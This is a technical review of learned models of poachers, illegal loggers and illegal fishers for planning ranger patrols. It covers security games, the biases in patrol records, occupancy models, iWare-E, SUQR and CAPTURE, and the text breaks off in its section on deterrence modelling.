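# Learned models of poachers, illegal loggers and illegal fishers for planning patrols: linear models, Gaussian processes and generative models

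## Patrols, poachers and the game between them

Green security is the protection of wildlife, forests and fish stocks from people who take them illegally. Park rangers, forest guards and coast guards do most of this work by patrolling on foot, by motorbike or by boat, and by removing the traps and other gear they find. Over the past dozen years, computer scientists have worked with some of them to forecast where illegal activity will occur next. The forecasts come from behavioural models, trained on past patrol records, that estimate where and how often people act illegally and how they respond to patrols.

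Until recently, these models were fairly simple. Some were linear models, which add up weighted features of a place, such as its distance from the nearest road. Others were decision trees, which sort places into groups by yes-or-no questions, or Gaussian processes, which forecast illegal activity in a place from similar places and attach a variance to each forecast. In 2025, researchers proposed replacing them with generative models, the family of neural networks that also produces synthetic images. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) introduced a diffusion model of poachers, which turns random noise into realistic patterns of snares step by step. A few months later, *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Both papers start from the view that the older models are too limited to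 capture how poachers behave. Even if that is true, whether it matters to rangers depends on what they need from a model to plan patrols.

### A large park and few rangers

Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia has 72 rangers for 4,300 square kilometres, or one for every 60 square kilometres even if all of them are on duty (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019, *Stay Ahead of Poachers*). Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda at one point had 60 rangers for almost 4,000 square kilometres (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020, *AI for Social Impact*). Some places have even fewer rangers for their size. *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers* (Yang, Ford and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2007 study that found one ranger per 167 square kilometres and, for comparison, gives a figure of about 28 police officers per square kilometre in New York City.

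The rangers seldom meet a poacher. In AIhub's *Interview with Lily Xu* (2021), Xu, the computer scientist who led the Srepok work, explains that poachers there tend not to carry guns. They set snares and return a week or so later to see what they have caught. A snare is a loop of brake cable or similar wire, tied to a strong sapling and either hung just above the ground or buried under leaves. WWF's *Staggering Number of Snares Threaten Wildlife in Southeast Asia* gives an estimate of 12.3 million snares in the protected areas of Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam.

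Snares are also very hard to see. In *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring*, O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues (2018) had teams plant 115 replica snares and snare lines in a Cambodian forest, then sent other teams to look for them. Each search team walked about two kilometres inside a one-kilometre square, and a single search found about a fifth of those present. The searchers knew that snares had been planted, so an ordinary patrol may well do worse. A patrol that finds no snares may therefore have missed some, a problem known as imperfect detection.

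With so few rangers, a lot depends on where they walk. *Catching needles in haystacks* (Pickles, 2026) reports that in the Kenyir Core Area, 1,200 square kilometres of mountain forest in Malaysia, the share of active poaching incursions that rangers detected rose from 16% to 50% after they changed how they planned routes, with the same number of teams. They planned the new routes using search theory, knowledge of how poachers use the terrain, and a running count of how long ago rangers last walked each route. This is a before-and-after comparison in one forest, so other things may have changed too. Still, it sets a fairly high bar for any trained model, which has to improve on careful planning by people who know the ground.

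Illegal logging and fishing pose much the same problem. In *Preventing Illegal Logging*, Mc Carthy, Tambe and colleagues (2016) used data from Madagascar to plan forest patrols. They had to choose which mix of teams to form as well as where to send them, because teams differ in cost and in what they can do. The US Coast Guard has tested a planning system called MIDAS against overfishing, according to *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018). Both projects are mainly about planning, whereas field tests of trained behavioural models have mostly concerned poaching.

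### A park of three cells

Researchers usually divide a protected area into cells, which are one-kilometre squares. A small example park has three cells. Cell A has a waterhole and many animals, cell B has fewer animals, and cell C is dry grassland with hardly any. The defender is a single ranger team that can search one cell a day. The adversary is a poacher who sets snares in one cell a day, but could also be an illegal logger or fisher. Patrol effort is how much the defender patrols a cell in a given period, usually measured in kilometres. If the team walks 4 km a day and spends 15 days of June in cell A, the patrol effort there is 60 km.

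Suppose a poacher gains 6 from a day's snaring in area A, 3 in B and 1 in C, but nothing in whichever area the rangers guard that day. The park loses whatever the poacher gains. If the rangers guard A every day, the poacher notices, moves to B and gains 3 a day. If they split their days evenly among the three areas, the poacher stays in A, is unguarded two days in three and gains 4 a day on average. The best plan is to roll a die each morning and guard A on a one, two, three or four and B on a five or six. The poacher's expected gain is then 6 × 1/3 = 2 in A, 3 × 2/3 = 2 in B and 1 in C. Any other plan would guard A or B less often and raise the poacher's expected gain there above 2.

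A plan that picks among several patrols at random with set probabilities is a mixed strategy. The randomness matters because people watch the rangers. Yang and colleagues write that some villagers living near Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda tell poachers when a patrol leaves and where it is going. A poacher who knows the probabilities still does not know which patrol will be picked tomorrow.

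Game theorists call this situation a Stackelberg security game. The defender moves first and commits to a mixed strategy. The adversary observes it, and then strikes wherever the expected return is highest. The defender's expected payoff when the adversary strikes a cell is

*c* × (payoff if a patrol covers the cell) + (1 − *c*) × (payoff if no patrol does),

where *c* is the probability that a patrol covers it. The adversary's payoff has the same form with different numbers. The only general assumption is that covering a cell helps the defender and hurts the adversary. Sinha and colleagues solve an example with four targets and two guards, and there too the best plan makes every target equally unrewarding: the adversary expects exactly zero from each.

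Parks adopted the idea from airports. Police at Los Angeles airport began using such a game in 2007 to decide where to patrol, and the US air marshals and Coast Guard followed.

### Green security games

*When Security Games Go Green* (Fang, Stone and Tambe, 2015) introduced the green security game, which makes three changes to account for the differences between airports and parks.

Poachers set snares all the time, whereas attacks on airports are rare. A green security game therefore runs over many rounds, each perhaps a month long. In each round, the defender sets a new mixed strategy against many adversaries who attack repeatedly.

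The adversaries are also not perfectly rational. Somebody who sets snares every week puts little thought into each one and may rely on outdated information about patrols. Fang and colleagues assume that adversaries respond to a weighted average of the defender's recent plans and choose cells partly by chance, with attractive cells more likely (quantal response). Such a poacher will sometimes set snares in cell C of the small park, even though C is never the best choice. Rangers who follow the die never go there, so they don't remove the snares.

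Finally, poaching gives planners data to learn from, whereas terrorist attacks provide almost none. At Murchison Falls, rangers remove more than a thousand snares a year and record where they found them. They usually cannot tell who set a snare, so these records describe a park's poachers as a population and reveal little about any one of them.

Because patrols are repeated and poachers are slow to react to changes in them, a defender can gain by changing strategy. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a ranger guards one of two equally valuable areas each day. All last year the ranger chose at random, which catches 50% of the snares. The poachers update their behaviour every two weeks, based on the ranger strategy they last observed. On 1 January the ranger starts guarding the first area every day. The poachers are still responding to last year's strategy, so they split their snares evenly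 and the ranger catches half. By mid-January they have noticed the change and all move to the second area, but the ranger moves there on the same day and catches every snare for the rest of the month. The ranger therefore catches 75% of the snares over the whole month.

Planning ahead works only because poachers are slow to react to changes in patrols. In simulations where adversaries had full knowledge of the current plan, it gained almost nothing. It helped clearly when adversaries gave the current plan less than half of the weight. It could also backfire, because adversaries could exploit the plan if the defender assumed their memory was shorter than it was. The simulations used randomly drawn payoffs, so the 75% is not a forecast for a real park. They do show that the gain depends heavily on predicting the adversary's reactions correctly.

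### What a planner needs from a model

A park manager planning next month's patrols needs to know where illegal activity is likely, how uncertain that forecast is, and how offenders will react to the new patrols. A model can be good at estimating one of these and useless for another.

Patrol planners need to know where illegal activity is likely, and a ranking of locations is often enough. Rangers who can reach only forty of four thousand map cells mostly want to know which forty are most likely to have activity.

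Rangers have not patrolled everywhere, so managers need a reliable measure of a forecast's uncertainty when deciding where to send them. The Gaussian process that Xu and colleagues trained made its least certain predictions for the southeast of Murchison Falls, where rangers had patrolled very little. A manager might avoid such an area because a patrol that finds nothing saves no animals, or send a patrol to find out whether poachers are active there. Managers of new parks with only a few months of records face this choice nearly everywhere.

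The adversary's reaction is the hardest of the three. Patrols in a cell may reduce later illegal activity there (deterrence) or push it into nearby cells (displacement). In the AIhub interview, Xu describes poachers moving to other parts of a park once they realise that rangers are seizing their snares. A model trained only on past snare locations reflects how poachers behaved under past patrols. If every team goes to the model's top-ranked cells, its forecast begins to go out of date, possibly within weeks.

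### Predictive distributions and three scores

To express uncertainty usefully, a model has to give a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome, rather than one best guess. For example, a model might predict an average of one snare a month for both a cell by a river and a cell by a road. For the river cell, it gives nearly all the probability to exactly one snare. For the road cell, it gives a 90% chance of no snares and a 10% chance of ten, so a monthly patrol there would usually find nothing and occasionally find ten snares. If the model only predicts whether a cell will see any activity, a single probability is the whole distribution. Predicting counts requires a probability for each possible count, and a joint distribution requires still more, since it also covers which cells adversaries hit at the same time.

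Researchers mostly compare models by three scores. Here is a forecast for five cells and what rangers then found:

| Cell | Snares forecast | Snares found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen cell with activity ranks above a randomly chosen one without any. Cell 2 ranks above three of the four empty cells, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

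AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cells that had activity, and recall is the share of cells with activity that the model flagged. Flagging cells in ranked order, cell 1 alone gives a precision and recall of 0, and adding cell 2 gives a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. With only one active cell, the AUPR is the precision once that cell is flagged, here 0.5. Guessing gives an AUPR of roughly the share of cells that are active, here 0.2.

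AUC and AUPR can differ widely when activity is rare. If one cell in 1,000 has snares and a model ranks ten empty cells above it, the AUC is 0.99 but the AUPR is 1/11, or about 0.09, and a team with time to search only the ten top-ranked cells finds nothing. Real records can be nearly that unbalanced. Xu and colleagues found poaching in only 0.36% of their records from Srepok. A drawback of AUPR is that the score expected from a random ranking rises with the share of active cells. That share was 14.3% in their Murchison Falls records and 4.7% in those from Queen Elizabeth, so the same AUPR would mean different things in the two parks.

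Mean squared error applies to counts. The errors in the table are 4, −2, 2, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 25, so the mean over five cells is 5. The miss in cell 1 accounts for 16 of the 25. The score depends only on the best guess for each cell, so a model that captured the difference between the river cell and the road cell would score no better than one that forecast a single snare for both. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* compares forecasts on poaching data by mean squared error. This is evidence about averages, but the case for a diffusion model is mostly about the rest of the distribution.

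### From PAWS to generative models

Most of the behavioural models for poaching belong to one line of work, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS), which Yang and colleagues began in 2014 with Queen Elizabeth National Park. CAPTURE, a Bayesian network, followed in 2016. INTERCEPT, which is a set of decision trees, and a hybrid model both appeared in 2017, and the ensemble iWare-E appeared in 2018. Xu and colleagues added Gaussian processes to iWare-E in 2019, and a logistic regression of deterrence appeared in 2021. The diffusion model dates from March 2025, and Kong and colleagues published their flow-matching model, WildFlow, that August.

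## Preparing patrol records for a model

Rangers in more than 800 protected areas record their patrols in SMART, a program built by a group of conservation organisations. Each entry gives a position, a time, a patrol leader, a means of transport and an observation, such as an elephant, a cut tree or a snare. A behavioural model instead needs one row for each cell in each period, with the cell's features and a label for whether rangers found illegal activity there. How researchers convert entries into rows limits what any model can learn, however flexible it is.

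### From GPS points to rows

Xu and colleagues divide a park into the usual one-kilometre grid cells and time into quarters. Rangers plan new patrols about that often, and a quarter is short enough to show seasonal changes. Kong and colleagues use months instead. Shorter periods track changes in poaching more closely, but rangers reach fewer cells in each period and visit each cell fewer times.

The next step is to calculate the patrol effort in each cell. Rangers' GPS units store a position whenever the rangers record a sighting, and otherwise about every 30 minutes. Xu and colleagues connect successive positions to rebuild the route and add up the kilometres inside each cell. A team on foot covers only a kilometre or two between positions, so the rebuilt route is close to the real one. Rangers in Srepok ride motorbikes, and at 20 km an hour they would cross ten cells between positions,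 so a straight line may run through cells that nobody entered. In *Spatio-temporal trends of illegal activities from ranger collected data*, Critchlow, Plumptre and colleagues spread each patrol's effort over the likely routes between two positions instead of drawing one line. They did this on a 500-metre grid of Queen Elizabeth for 5,867 patrols between 1999 and 2012.

Kilometres are a rough measure of searching, since half an hour spent searching a thicket looks the same in the records as half an hour spent on lunch. Finds also slightly distort the map of effort. Rangers record a GPS position for each snare, so the reconstructed route always passes through the cell where they found it, but a cell where they saw nothing counts as patrolled only if the reconstructed route happens to cross it.

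Xu and colleagues then attach about 20 features to each cell. Some describe the cell itself, such as slope, forest cover, animal density and plant growth. Others are distances to the nearest river, road, village, patrol post or park boundary. Kong and colleagues add monthly rainfall and temperature. Both teams include the cell's patrol effort from the previous period, since past patrols may deter poachers. Xu and colleagues leave the current period's effort out of the features because nobody knows it when the forecast is made.

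The label is 1 if rangers found a sign of poaching (a snare, a firearm, a cartridge or a dead animal) in the cell during the period, and 0 if they did not.

### The three parks

Murchison Falls in Uganda is a large savanna park of roughly circular shape. Its core is well protected, and most poaching happens near the edges. Queen Elizabeth, 500 km away, is half the size, with more scrub and woodland, and its long shape makes the centre easy to reach from outside. Srepok in Cambodia has denser vegetation, and in the wet season many of its rivers are impossible to cross, which changes where both rangers and poachers can go. Xu and colleagues prepared six years of records from each:

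| | Murchison Falls | Queen Elizabeth | Srepok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 4,613 | 2,522 | 3,750 |
| Rows (one cell in one quarter) | 18,254 | 19,864 | 43,269 |
| Rows where rangers found poaching | 2,602 | 937 | 155 |
| Share of positive labels | 14.3% | 4.7% | 0.36% |
| Average effort (km per cell) | 1.75 | 2.08 | 3.96 |

Srepok has the most patrol effort per cell and by far the fewest finds, but it may not have the least poaching. Rangers there told Xu and colleagues that they remove two or three hundred snares in an average month. Even at half that rate, they would have removed thousands of snares from just 155 cell-quarters in six years. Either snares in Srepok are very densely clustered or many finds are missing from the data. Rangers on motorbikes also see less, and a team that hears a poacher in the distance may give chase before recording its finds.

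### Four faults in the records

Positive labels are rare. In Srepok, a model that forecast no poaching anywhere would be right 99.6% of the time but would not help rangers choose where to patrol. Xu and colleagues trained on samples that left out many of the negative rows, which raised AUC on the Srepok data by 15% on average. Kong and colleagues instead limited the map to areas around the 20 cells with the most recorded poaching, growing each into a group of at most 25 cells by adding neighbours. This makes positives more common, but their results describe the known trouble spots rather than the whole park.

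The records also miss much illegal activity. In *Experimentally assessing the effect of search effort on snare detectability* (2020), Ibbett, Milner-Gulland and Beale had local guides hide 886 snares in quarter-square-kilometre plots in another Cambodian sanctuary. Three teams searched each plot in turn and together missed 58% of the snares. An hour's search, or about 2 km of walking, had a 20% chance of finding any given snare, compared with about 8% for a quarter of an hour and about 30% for an hour and a half. Skill also mattered, as three searchers made over 40% of the finds. O'Kelly and colleagues found a similar detection rate in the earlier Cambodian trial. If a cell has ten snares, each with an independent 20% chance of being found, rangers have an 89% chance of finding at least one. A label of 0 is therefore much better evidence against a large snare line than against a lone snare.

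Rangers go where they expect trouble, which biases the records even if they detect all the poaching in the cells they visit. Suppose that 100 riverside cells have identical features and poachers are active in 16 of them. Tips from villagers lead rangers to 20 of the cells, of which 12 are active. A model trained on those 20 cells would put the risk in riverside cells at 60%, when the true figure is 16%. Gholami (2019), in *Predicting and Planning against Real-world Adversaries*, estimates that rangers in the Ugandan parks reach only about 60% of the area in a year. They reach much less in a single quarter. With one row per cell per quarter, six years of complete records for Murchison Falls would have about 110,700 rows, but the dataset has 18,254. The missing rows are presumably for cells that no patrol entered in that quarter.

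Dividing finds by effort does not remove the bias. Critchlow and colleagues compared three ways of measuring trends in six classes of illegal activity at Queen Elizabeth. The raw counts rose in all six. Finds per unit of effort fell for snaring and other non-commercial poaching and rose for timber and charcoal cutting. When they estimated the chance of detection separately, both trends disappeared, and only cattle encroachment and non-commercial plant harvesting had clearly increased.

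Finally, conditions change so fast that old records mislead. Parks hire more rangers, wildlife prices rise, and loggers open new areas. Srepok had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016. Xu and colleagues had up to 18 years of data for each park but trained on three years and tested on the fourth, and Kong and colleagues also used at most three. How many years to use is a judgement, and Gholami trained on six years of records from the same Ugandan parks. Three years is only 12 quarters or 36 months, which is very little data for a neural network. Adding records from other parks does not easily solve this, because terrain, rangers and poaching patterns differ too much between parks.

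### The occupancy model

Ecologists had already worked on missed detections in wildlife surveys, where a volunteer may hear no toads at a pond because the night was quiet. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, treat the presence of a species at a site as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and estimate its probability together with the probability of detecting the species. In their data, volunteers in Maryland heard American toads at 34% of wetland sites, while the model estimated that toads were present at 49%.

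In a park, the hidden fact is whether poachers were active in a cell during a month. Let *r* be the probability that they were, and let *p*ⱼ be the probability that rangers find something on visit *j* if poachers were active. Let *y*ⱼ be 1 if rangers found something on visit *j* and 0 otherwise.

If poachers were active, each visit contributes *p*ⱼ when it succeeds and 1 − *p*ⱼ when it fails. Multiplying these over independent visits gives the probability of the whole record:

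L = ∏ⱼ pⱼ^(yⱼ) × (1 − pⱼ)^(1 − yⱼ)

If poachers were not active, there was nothing to find. A record of empty visits then has probability 1 and any other record has probability 0. Let *e* be 1 if every visit came up empty and 0 otherwise. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities and adding them gives the likelihood:

P(record) = r × L + (1 − r) × e

For three visits with a find only on the second, the likelihood is *r*(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₃). For three empty visits it is *r*(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃) + (1 − *r*), because either rangers missed the poaching three times or there was none. Researchers fit the model by looking for the values of *r* and *p* that maximise the product of these terms over all cells and months. Usually *r* depends on the features of the cell and *p* on the kilometres walked. Kong and colleagues train the detection part of WildFlow on this likelihood.

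If *r* is 0.3 in a cell and rangers find nothing on two visits, each with a detection chance of 0.2, the probability that poachers were active and rangers missed them twice is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.192. The probability that there were no poachers is 0.7, so the chance that poaching occurred, given the two empty visits, is 0.192 / (0.192 + 0.7), or about 0.215. The ordinary label for this cell would be 0. At the same detection rate, the probability falls below 5% only after ten empty visits.

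In practice, *r* and *p* are unknown and must be estimated from repeat visits. Imagine 1,000 such cells with two visits each. On average, rangers find something on both visits in 12 cells, on one visit in 96 and on neither in 892. Only 12 of the 108 cells with finds have them on both visits, so each visit must miss a lot, and a simple count of 10.8% active cells is too low. The values that fit these counts exactly are *p* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.3.

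The estimate depends heavily on those 12 cells. MacKenzie and colleagues simulated surveys of 20 to 60 sites and found that, with two visits, the estimates were reasonable only when the detection chance was at least 0.5. They advise against trusting an occupancy estimate near 1 if the detection chance is below 0.15 and there were fewer than seven visits. A park's thousands of cells help, but the worked case still has the kind of visits they warn about. The fit can also fail when finds are rare. Critchlow and colleagues fitted an occupancy model to each activity in each year at Queen Elizabeth, and 13 of the 84 fits failed, mostly where rangers had recorded fewer than ten events.

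### iWare-E

iWare-E, which is short for imperfect-observation-aware ensemble, has no hidden variable. It uses the fact that a label of 0 means more in a cell where rangers walked 8 km than in one where they walked 300 metres. An ensemble is a set of models whose forecasts are combined, and in iWare-E each model trains on a different selection of rows.

Gholami sets 16 thresholds of patrol effort, from 0 to 7.5 km in steps of 0.5 km. For each threshold, she drops the negative rows with less effort and keeps every positive row, because a snare found on a short patrol is still a valid positive. She then trains a model on the remaining rows. Each model is a group of decision trees or support vector machines.

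| Row | Effort (km) | Label | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1 km | Threshold 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 0 | kept | dropped | dropped |
| b | 0.4 | 1 | kept | kept | kept |
| c | 1.2 | 0 | kept | kept | dropped |
| d | 3.0 | 1 | kept | kept | kept |
| e | 6.0 | 0 | kept | kept | kept |

To make a forecast, a planner has to state how much effort the cell will get. The forecast combines only the models with thresholds at or below that effort, so 1.2 km uses the models for 0, 0.5 and 1 km. For a test in Queen Elizabeth, Gholami assumed 4.5 km per cell in each quarter, which uses ten models, and set their weights on a separate year of data. Xu and colleagues later chose the weights by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and checking on the rest). They also placed the thresholds at percentiles of effort, so that no model had too few rows. iWare-E raised AUC by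 0.1 on average across their parks and base models.

The forecast is the chance that poachers strike and rangers find the evidence, whereas the occupancy model's *r* is the chance that poachers strike. The forecast is also likely to be too high. Suppose rangers walked 1 km in each of 900 cells and found poaching in 45, and walked 8 km in each of 100 cells and found it in 20. The model for 7.5 km trains on all 65 positives but only the 80 negatives from well-patrolled cells. If current effort is not among the features, the model will estimate the chance of a find as 65/145, or 45%, although rangers who walked 8 km found poaching in only 20% of cells. The ranking of cells, and so the AUC, may still be good. But a planner who wants to compare the effect of an extra kilometre of patrol in different cells needs accurate probabilities, and would have to recalibrate them.

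Even the strictest threshold leaves many doubtful negatives. Walking 7.5 km in a one-kilometre cell is just under 2 km for each quarter of a square kilometre. In the trial by Ibbett and colleagues, people who searched that much missed a given snare about four times in five. Ugandan savanna may be easier to search than Cambodian forest, but rangers on patrol also have things to do besides looking for snares.

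### When the assumptions fail

Both methods assume that there are no false positives. A snare is proof that somebody set it, but it may be left over from last year or recorded in the wrong cell, which produces a find where there was no current poaching. Miller (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, notes that ecologists had paid much less attention to false positives than to missed detections. An occupancy model treats a cell as certainly active after a single false find. Too many cells with only one find over many visits would suggest that some finds are false. With a detection chance of 0.2 per visit and ten visits, active cells with two or more finds should outnumber those with exactly one by more than two to one. iWare-E has no such check, and it keeps a false find in all 16 training sets.

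The occupancy model also assumes that visits are independent and that poachers do not arrive or leave partway through the period. Visits were not independent in the Cambodian trial, where searchers found 17% of the snares that no earlier team had found, 33% of those that one team had found and 54% of those that two had found. Some snares are easier to see, and earlier teams may have left tracks. Repeat finds of the same snares make the estimated detection rate too high, so the model underestimates poaching.

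Rangers can cause the opposite error, an overestimate of occupancy, by removing the snares they find. Suppose they now find nothing on the second visit to half of the 12 cells that had two finds. They would then have found something twice in 6 cells and once in 102. The best fit moves to a detection chance of 0.11 and an occupancy of 0.54, although the true values are still 0.2 and 0.3. *Applied Raptor Ecology* describes the same overestimate for nest surveys in which birds leave partway through the season. With two visits per cell and constant *r* and *p*, the model fits the numbers of cells with no finds, one find and two finds perfectly, so the fit can't reveal the error. The only sign is a drop in finds from the first visit to the second, here from 60 to 54, which could easily be chance. Three or more visits allow a real check.

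Reliable effort records matter for both methods, especially iWare-E, which uses effort alone to decide which data to drop. If the records are sound, the share of positive rows should rise with effort, as Xu and colleagues found in all three parks. But it would also rise if rangers spent more time where they already expected snares. Sending some patrols to cells at random would separate the two explanations. It would also supply data from places that rangers normally avoid, a gap that neither the occupancy model nor iWare-E can fill. Critchlow and colleagues recommend regular patrols in quiet areas for a related reason, because illegal activity moves over the years.

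### Records of illegal fishing and logging

At sea, the most convenient records are the positions that many large vessels broadcast through the automatic identification system (AIS). AIS exists mainly to prevent collisions, but anyone with a receiver can log the signals. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* used neural networks to detect vessels in satellite images from 2017 to 2021, compared them with AIS signals, and found that 72–76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked. Much of the untracked fishing was around South Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa. Global Fishing Watch, which led the study, had been mapping fishing from AIS since 2012. Fernando Paolo, who worked on the study, told Mongabay (*AI and satellite data map true scale of untracked fishing*, 2024) that the group knew its maps were missing a lot, but not how much or where.

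The gaps in AIS records are uneven enough to distort comparisons between regions. According to ESA's *Sentinel-1 and AI reveal 75% of fishing vessels not tracked*, public data suggest that Asia and Europe have similar numbers of fishing vessels, although Asia has far more. An untracked vessel is not necessarily breaking the law, because many do not have to broadcast, but a captain can also switch the signal off before entering a closed area. Rangers miss snares mostly because they did not search enough, whereas AIS can miss a boat because its captain does not want to be seen. More effort by the coast guard would not make those records more complete.

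Satellite images avoid that problem, and repeated passes over the same water resemble repeated visits to a cell. Boats move within hours, though, so an occupancy model would need very short periods. The images also show large vessels much better than small inshore boats, and they do not show whether a boat has a licence. Patrol boats and aircraft can spot small boats, and boarding parties can check a boat's papers and catch. Their records cover only the routes they took, in weather that allowed patrols, so they have the same selection problem as the park records.

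For illegal logging, satellite alerts can flag patches that have lost their tree cover, including in forest that no patrol enters. The alerts work best for clearings and can miss loggers who take a few valuable trees and leave the canopy mostly closed. Cloud can also hide a clearing from optical satellites for weeks. Distinguishing illegal felling from legal felling in a concession requires a map of permits.

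Rangers on foot can find stumps, sawn timber and charcoal kilns under the canopy. At Queen Elizabeth, Critchlow and colleagues used such finds to locate most of the commercial cutting in one part of the Maramagambo Forest in the south-east. Between 1999 and 2012, this cutting became less common near roads and rivers and more common in dense forest, which is harder to patrol. A model trained only on satellite alerts would mostly send rangers to clearings, which farmers may have made, while people cut single hardwoods elsewhere.

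## Fitting a linear model of where adversaries strike

Once the records are in rows, the simplest behavioural model to fit is a linear one. Its weighted sum for each cell must be converted into a probability that somebody strikes there. The first rule researchers used for this comes from economics, where it describes how people choose among options in experiments.

### Quantal response and SUQR

Under quantal response, people choose better options more often, but not always. The chance that a poacher picks cell *i* is

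P(i) = exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ)

where *U* is the expected return from a cell and the sum runs over all cells. The number λ measures how rational the poacher is. At λ = 0 the poacher picks a cell at random, and as λ grows the choice settles on the best cell.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept this rule but replaced the expected return with a weighted sum:

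Ûᵢ = w₁ × coverage + w₂ × reward + w₃ × penalty

Subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR, scores each cell by a weighted sum of its coverage, reward and penalty. Coverage is the probability that a patrol guards the cell, the reward is what the poacher gains if the cell is unguarded, and the penalty is what the poacher loses if it is guarded. The weights were −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty, estimated from 33 people who played an online game in which they chose one of eight targets to attack while three guards protected some of them.

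Under the best plan for the small three-cell park, with no penalties, a poacher's expected payoff is 2 in cell A, 2 in B and 1 in C. For this plan, the table compares SUQR with quantal response, whose λ = 0.76 comes from an earlier run of the same online game.

| Cell | Coverage | Reward | Quantal response | SUQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 6 | 40.5% | 0.8% |
| B | 1/3 | 3 | 40.5% | 7.2% |
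| C | 0 | 1 | 19.0% | 91.9% |

For cell A, the SUQR sum is −9.85 × 2/3 + 0.37 × 6 = −4.35, and exp(−4.35) is 0.013. The same steps give 0.114 for B and 1.448 for C. The last column is each of these values divided by their total, 1.574.

The two models' predictions of where the snares will be are completely different. The SUQR weights imply that poachers care a great deal about not getting caught. Ten more percentage points of coverage deter them as much as a 2.7-point drop in reward. A planner who trusted these weights would leave cell C open on purpose, because poachers who go there do little harm.

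SUQR adds coverage to reward, whereas a rational poacher would multiply the reward by the chance of getting away with it. As a result, SUQR predicts that even a worthless cell with no patrols would attract two-thirds as many poachers as C. It still fitted people's choices better than quantal response did. Nguyen and colleagues tested the models on 100 other games and counted those in which the players' choices were statistically consistent with the forecast. The share was 51% for SUQR, 8% for quantal response, and 44% for a version of SUQR with two more weights, for the defender's own reward and penalty.

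The weights changed with the players and the game. They were −11.0, 0.54 and 0.35 for experts from an Israeli intelligence unit, and −15.29, 0.53 and 0.34 for a game with 24 targets. The signs and the order of importance stayed the same, so the general pattern probably holds, but a park manager could not use these weights as they are. Gholami points out that researchers learned most such models from people playing games in a laboratory, using methods that could not handle a park of thousands of cells.

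SUQR also fixes the total amount of poaching in advance. The chances of a strike add up to 1 over all cells, so a poacher who avoids one cell must strike another. If rangers raised coverage by ten points in every cell, the forecast would not change. A park therefore cannot use this model to find out whether more patrols would reduce poaching.

### CAPTURE

*CAPTURE* (Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) dropped the fixed total and forecast each cell separately. It uses the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), to turn any sum *s* into a probability, so a sum of 0 gives 50% and a sum of −3 gives 4.7%. The weights are easiest to read as changes in the odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Adding *d* to the sum multiplies the odds by eᵈ.

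CAPTURE has two layers. The attack layer gives the probability that poachers strike a cell in a season:

P(attack) = logistic(weighted sum of past attack, coverage and features)

The detection layer gives the probability that rangers find a sign if poachers did strike:

P(find, given attack) = coverage × logistic(weighted sum of features)

The features are animal density, slope, habitat, plant growth and the distances to rivers, roads and villages. Rangers don't find every attack, so attacks are a hidden variable, as in the occupancy model. Here, though, an attack in one season changes the chance of an attack in the next. To fit the model, Nguyen and colleagues alternate between estimating how likely each hidden attack is under the current weights and updating the weights to match those estimates. They repeat this from 20 starting points because it can settle on a local optimum.

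One fit to records of non-commercial poaching in Queen Elizabeth had weights of 4.27 on a past attack and −1.40 on coverage. An attack the season before therefore multiplies the odds of another by about 70, which would raise a cell's chance of attack from 4.7% to 78%. Going from no coverage to certain coverage cuts the odds to about a quarter.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CAPTURE on twelve years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park, training on four years at a time and forecasting the fifth. For commercial poaching, its average AUC was 0.75, against 0.58 for SUQR and 0.57 for logistic regression. Without the dependence on past attacks, CAPTURE still scored 0.71, so most of its gain over logistic regression came from something else, presumably the detection layer. The results for non-commercial poaching were similar.

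The weight on coverage is less convincing. From 2009 to 2014 it was −10.69, −4.35, −0.7, −2.21, −1.78 and −17.39. Raising coverage by ten percentage points would cut the odds of an attack by 7% with the 2011 weight and by 82% with the 2014 weight. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the changes to patrols affecting poachers more in some years than in others. It seems more likely that the estimate is unstable, since successive training sets share three of their four years. Coverage also enters both the attack and detection layers. If more patrols bring few extra finds, poachers may have stayed away or the snares may have been hard to see, and the records contain little evidence to tell which.

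### A logistic model of deterrence

Rangers remove only an estimated 10% of snares. Of 2,063 observations of poaching in Queen Elizabeth between 2010 and 2016, only 111 were of poachers themselves, and 54 of those led to arrests or fines. So if patrols protect many animals, they must do so largely by discouraging people from setting snares. Xu, Perrault and colleagues tried to measure this effect in *Game Theory on the Ground* (2020). *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) presents a revised analysis and builds a planning method, MIRROR, on it.

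Their model is a logistic regression of whether rangers find illegal activity in a cell in a given period:

P(find in cell i) = logistic(zᵢ + γ × current effort + β × past effort)

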